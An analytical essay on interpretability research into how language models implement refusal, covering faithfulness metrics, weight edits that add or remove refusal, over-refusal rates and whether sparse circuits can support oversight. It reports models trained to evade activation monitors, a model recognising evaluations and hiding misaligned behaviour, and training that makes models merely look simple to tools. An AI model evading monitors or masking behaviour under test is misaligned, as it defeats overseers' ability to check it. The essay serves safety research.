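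Averages can hide a similar problem. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 on 95 inputs and 0 on five has a mean of 0.95, the same as a circuit that scores 0.95 on all 100. The five inputs on which the first circuit fails may be the ones that matter, such as requests containing an unusual trigger.

When researchers divide one average score by another, the circuit can fail on even more inputs. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the full model scores 4 on 90 inputs and 1.9 on another ten. A circuit that matches the model on the 90 inputs and scores 0 on the other ten has a faithfulness of 360/379, which is again 95%, although it fails on a tenth of the inputs.

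Rare inputs may also be missing from the test. If a trigger occurs in one request out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### How sparse refusal is

Refusal is a good case for comparing these uses. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, overseers want to know whether that training will hold, and researchers disagree about how much of the network is involved. Between them, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, and Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, list several earlier answers:

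- a single direction in the residual stream;
- several independent directions, or a cone containing many directions that each affect refusal;
- a single MLP neuron that is sufficient;
- about 5% of neurons, or about 3% of the weights.

Some of these answers are compatible because they are counts of different things. Every attention block and MLP can write to the same direction, so most of the network may contribute to a single direction. Because the residual stream has no privileged basis, one direction doesn't correspond to any particular number of units.

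One of the sparsest results comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary work. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement of harmful intent. Adjusting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This is a large effect for one feature, but the test format is very narrow, and the result doesn't show that the same feature controls refusal in ordinary conversation.

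Sparsity is less pronounced when measured in larger units. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) intervened on the refusal direction in four open models and looked for the attention and MLP blocks that were enough to reproduce the effect of intervening on the residual stream. Depending on the model, 28% to 48% of the blocks before a chosen layer gave 88% to 101% of the full effect. The effect is therefore not spread evenly across all blocks, but a third of the blocks is still a great deal of computation because each MLP contains thousands of neurons.

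Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the residual stream's dimensions carry the signal, and they take this as evidence of a privileged basis. But the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one, which casts doubt on that interpretation. They kept enough of the direction's largest entries to make up 95% of its squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the entries. In a random direction with Gaussian entries, the largest 55% would make up the same share.

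Their control doesn't settle the matter. They rotated the refusal direction at random, and the intervention almost stopped working. But they didn't rotate the activations, so the new direction no longer pointed toward refusal and would probably have failed even with every dimension included. Rotating both together would be a better test.

Zong and colleagues studied where in a model safety training makes its changes. Using two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They then counted refusals on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered. In the first pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the benchmark, compared with 2 to 10 for attention weights. In the second pair, MLP weights produced 4 to 21 refusals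 and attention weights produced 0 to 5. On every benchmark, the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. However, these models have at least four times as many weights in their MLPs as in their attention blocks, which may explain part of the gap.

They also divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, choosing the most helpful block at each step. All six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first, but the effect was less impressive than this agreement suggests. In the second pair of models, those layers alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks. On the benchmark where they produced none, no other block produced any either, so the search broke the tie by counting other safe answers. In a larger test on the first pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block produced 11.

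The size of a sufficient set also depends on the kind of harm. Eswar and colleagues studied rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. They looked for rows that favoured compliance on harmful requests more than on matched harmless ones, set them to zero, and measured how often the model refused. Zeroing 1% to 2% of the rows was enough for requests involving hate or crime, but legal topics needed 5% to 15%. Refusal may therefore be sparse for some kinds of harmful requests but not for others.

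### Different weights with the same effect

A developer who wants to edit refusal, or protect it from later changes, needs to know whether a sufficient set is the only one. Eswar and colleagues tested this most thoroughly, in an audit of 70 combinations of model, kind of harm and method for choosing rows. The four models had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the methods were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for an output backward through the network.

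On Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the attribution methods raised refusal of hate and crime requests to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model refused 49% of the hate requests. For LRP, the researchers also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The chosen rows gave 81% refusal on hate and 77% on medical topics, while the random ones gave 27% and 0.3%. The result therefore depends on which rows are zeroed, not just how many per layer.

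Yet the two methods chose very different rows. Their top 1% lists had a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%, which means they shared 6% to 11% of their rows. Random lists of the same size would have an index of about 0.5%. An investigator who had only one of the lists, and saw it work where random rows failed, could easily have taken it for *the* refusal mechanism. Eswar and colleagues say that they tested sufficiency and specificity and do not claim necessity. Their edits also add refusals, so the rows they found may not be the ones that produced the model's existing refusals.

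Repeating a method doesn't solve this problem. Ranking rows by their average activation gave nearly the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But when the researchers used average activation to choose rows for the refusal test, refusal of hate requests fell from 49% to 12%, the opposite of the intended effect.

Siu and colleagues came closer to testing completeness because they also intervened on only the blocks their search had left out. The success rate was 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4-mini, so the chosen blocks seem to include most of what matters for refusal in those models. The rate was 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B. In the latter two, protecting only the chosen blocks would leave another way to affect refusal.

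A developer also can't predict the effect of an edit by adding up the effects of its parts. In one of the transplantation experiments, copying six of the seven MLP blocks produced 24 refusals out of 30, while copying all seven produced 19. With 100 prompts, the counts were 64 and 61, a difference small enough to be chance. In five of the six searches, adding safety-trained weights lowered the number of refusals in at least one step.

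### What an edit changes besides refusal

SAE latents might still allow more precise edits than a single dense direction, since an edit could leave most latents unchanged. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared the two in Gemma 2 9B. They measured how often each intervention led to a harmful answer, counting only coherent answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe. When both interventions changed the activations by the same total amount, the one using SAE latents led to harmful answers more often, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

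However, the dense intervention spread its change across all the layers, while the SAE intervention concentrated it in one. When both acted on the same layer, the dense direction had the larger effect, by 3 to 29 points, so the apparent advantage of sparsity had come from the unequal comparison. SAE latents also did much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but the researchers didn't run the same-layer comparison on those models.

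One study found no single latent that worked as a switch for refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Changing one latent at a time produced harmful answers to at most 4% of prompts, and to fewer than 0.2% on average. The single feature found in Claude 3.5 Haiku might therefore be specific to that model or to the narrow test used there.

The dense direction was clearly better for strengthening refusal. Gemma 2 9B initially complied with 91% of the harmful prompts in this test. Reducing compliance to 30% lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark by 3 points with the dense direction, but by 19 points with SAE latents. A sparse edit can also do damage that doesn't show up on a single benchmark. Removing 1,600 random latents left the general knowledge score almost unchanged, at 68% compared with 69%, but lowered the mathematics score from 70% to 38%.

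Measurements of refusal can be misleading. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, one safety classifier classified 47.7% of answers as harmful after an SAE intervention. A second classifier, which checked whether the answer did what the user had asked, put the figure at 0.8%.

Edits that increase refusal also tend to make models refuse harmless requests. In the larger transplantation test, transplanting the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. The researchers had selected harmless prompts that the safety-trained model refused, so 33% isn't the rate in ordinary use. In the 70-case audit, the edits raised refusal on a difficult set of harmless prompts from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

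Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, offer a possible explanation based on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that one general direction captured correct refusals across several tasks, but mistaken refusals had different directions for different tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis. At a later layer, the average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the one for correct refusals, so intervening on the general direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. The number of refusal directions may depend on which refusals one includes.

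Maskey and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer on. But the harmful and harmless texts came from different datasets, and they note that the classifier may have relied on differences in wording. A monitor built on such a classifier could score very well in testing and fail when a harmful request has unfamiliar wording.

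### Rewarding a model for looking simple

If overseers prefer models with small circuits, developers may start to train for small circuits. An interpretability tool could then measure smaller circuits without the model becoming any simpler. Suppose a tool counts neurons with attribution scores above 0.2, and it counts ten that each score 0.3. If training spreads the same work over 20 neurons that each score 0.15, the tool counts none, although the participation ratio has doubled from 10 to 20.

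*Neural Chameleons* (2025) provides direct evidence of this problem for monitors. The researchers trained language models to evade monitors that detect harmless concepts from activations, and the models' benchmark performance stayed intact. The models also evaded safety monitors that the researchers built after training, so using a new monitor is not a complete defence.

For measures of sparsity, the concern is still mostly theoretical. The closest evidence is that a gradient penalty tried by Erion and colleagues did not make networks rely on fewer inputs. Some kinds of training for sparsity avoid this fault. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, have few connections whatever tool is used to study them. Circuit Condensation is more open to the concern because it uses attribution both to prune the model and to confirm that the circuit has shrunk. Checking the circuit's size with a different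 kind of tool would be more convincing.

### Whether sparse circuits can support oversight

In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which accompanied its work on weight-sparse transformers, OpenAI argues for sparse circuits. It expects interpretability to help with oversight and give early warning of unsafe behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning is already useful, but that reasoning may stop being informative. An explanation built from individual connections requires fewer assumptions. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, OpenAI reports circuits that are both sufficient and necessary for the task.

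Someone editing a model needs evidence of necessity, so this goes beyond most of the refusal results. It doesn't show that researchers have found everything behind a tendency such as deception, which could take many forms and might appear only in unusual situations. OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than the most capable ones, that large parts of them remain unexplained, and that the approach may not extend to more capable systems.

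Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reject the larger ambition in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones. They also cite disappointing results, including a Google DeepMind test in which SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

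Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about unusual cases is strong against certification, because a circuit with 95% mean faithfulness can still fail on the inputs that matter. It is weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, which don't have to compress the whole model. The circuit for closing quotation marks, for example, is short because the task is simple. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, but a pattern such as a refusal direction can also miss unusual cases.

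Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large models are understandable. If Cammarata is right, investigators could study neurons directly and would have less need for sparse dictionaries. They would still have to show that the neurons they had studied covered every route to a dangerous behaviour.

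An incomplete finding can still be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the 0% was unreliable, even if other directions also represented being tested, and even though subtracting this one only partly removed the problem. Subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so a comparison with random directions of the same size would strengthen such a result.

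Methods that aren't sparse can also give useful warnings. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these can still be false, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

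The teams that did much of the early work on sparse features now put more weight on this kind of use. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

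Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. Real incidents have also made it necessary to investigate why a model acted as it did. Neither reason implies that decomposing a model into sparse parts is impossible. But unlike certification, monitoring and investigations can use incomplete findings.

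### What to ask for

Before relying on a sparse finding, an overseer could reasonably ask the investigators for the following:

- the number of units, the size of the pool they came from, and how the number changes with the threshold and the type of ablation;
- the same measurement on a suitable null model, such as random units with the same number in each layer;
- the performance of the rest of the model without these units, and the result of a serious search for a second set;
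- results for each kind of input, including the worst ones and unusual inputs chosen by someone who did not take part in the search;
- for a monitor, the rates of missed cases and false alarms on realistic data, compared with those of a simple classifier;
- for an edit, several tests of other abilities, and a comparison with a dense edit of the same size in the same layer;
- whether anyone used the measure to train or select the model and, if so, a reading from a different kind of tool.
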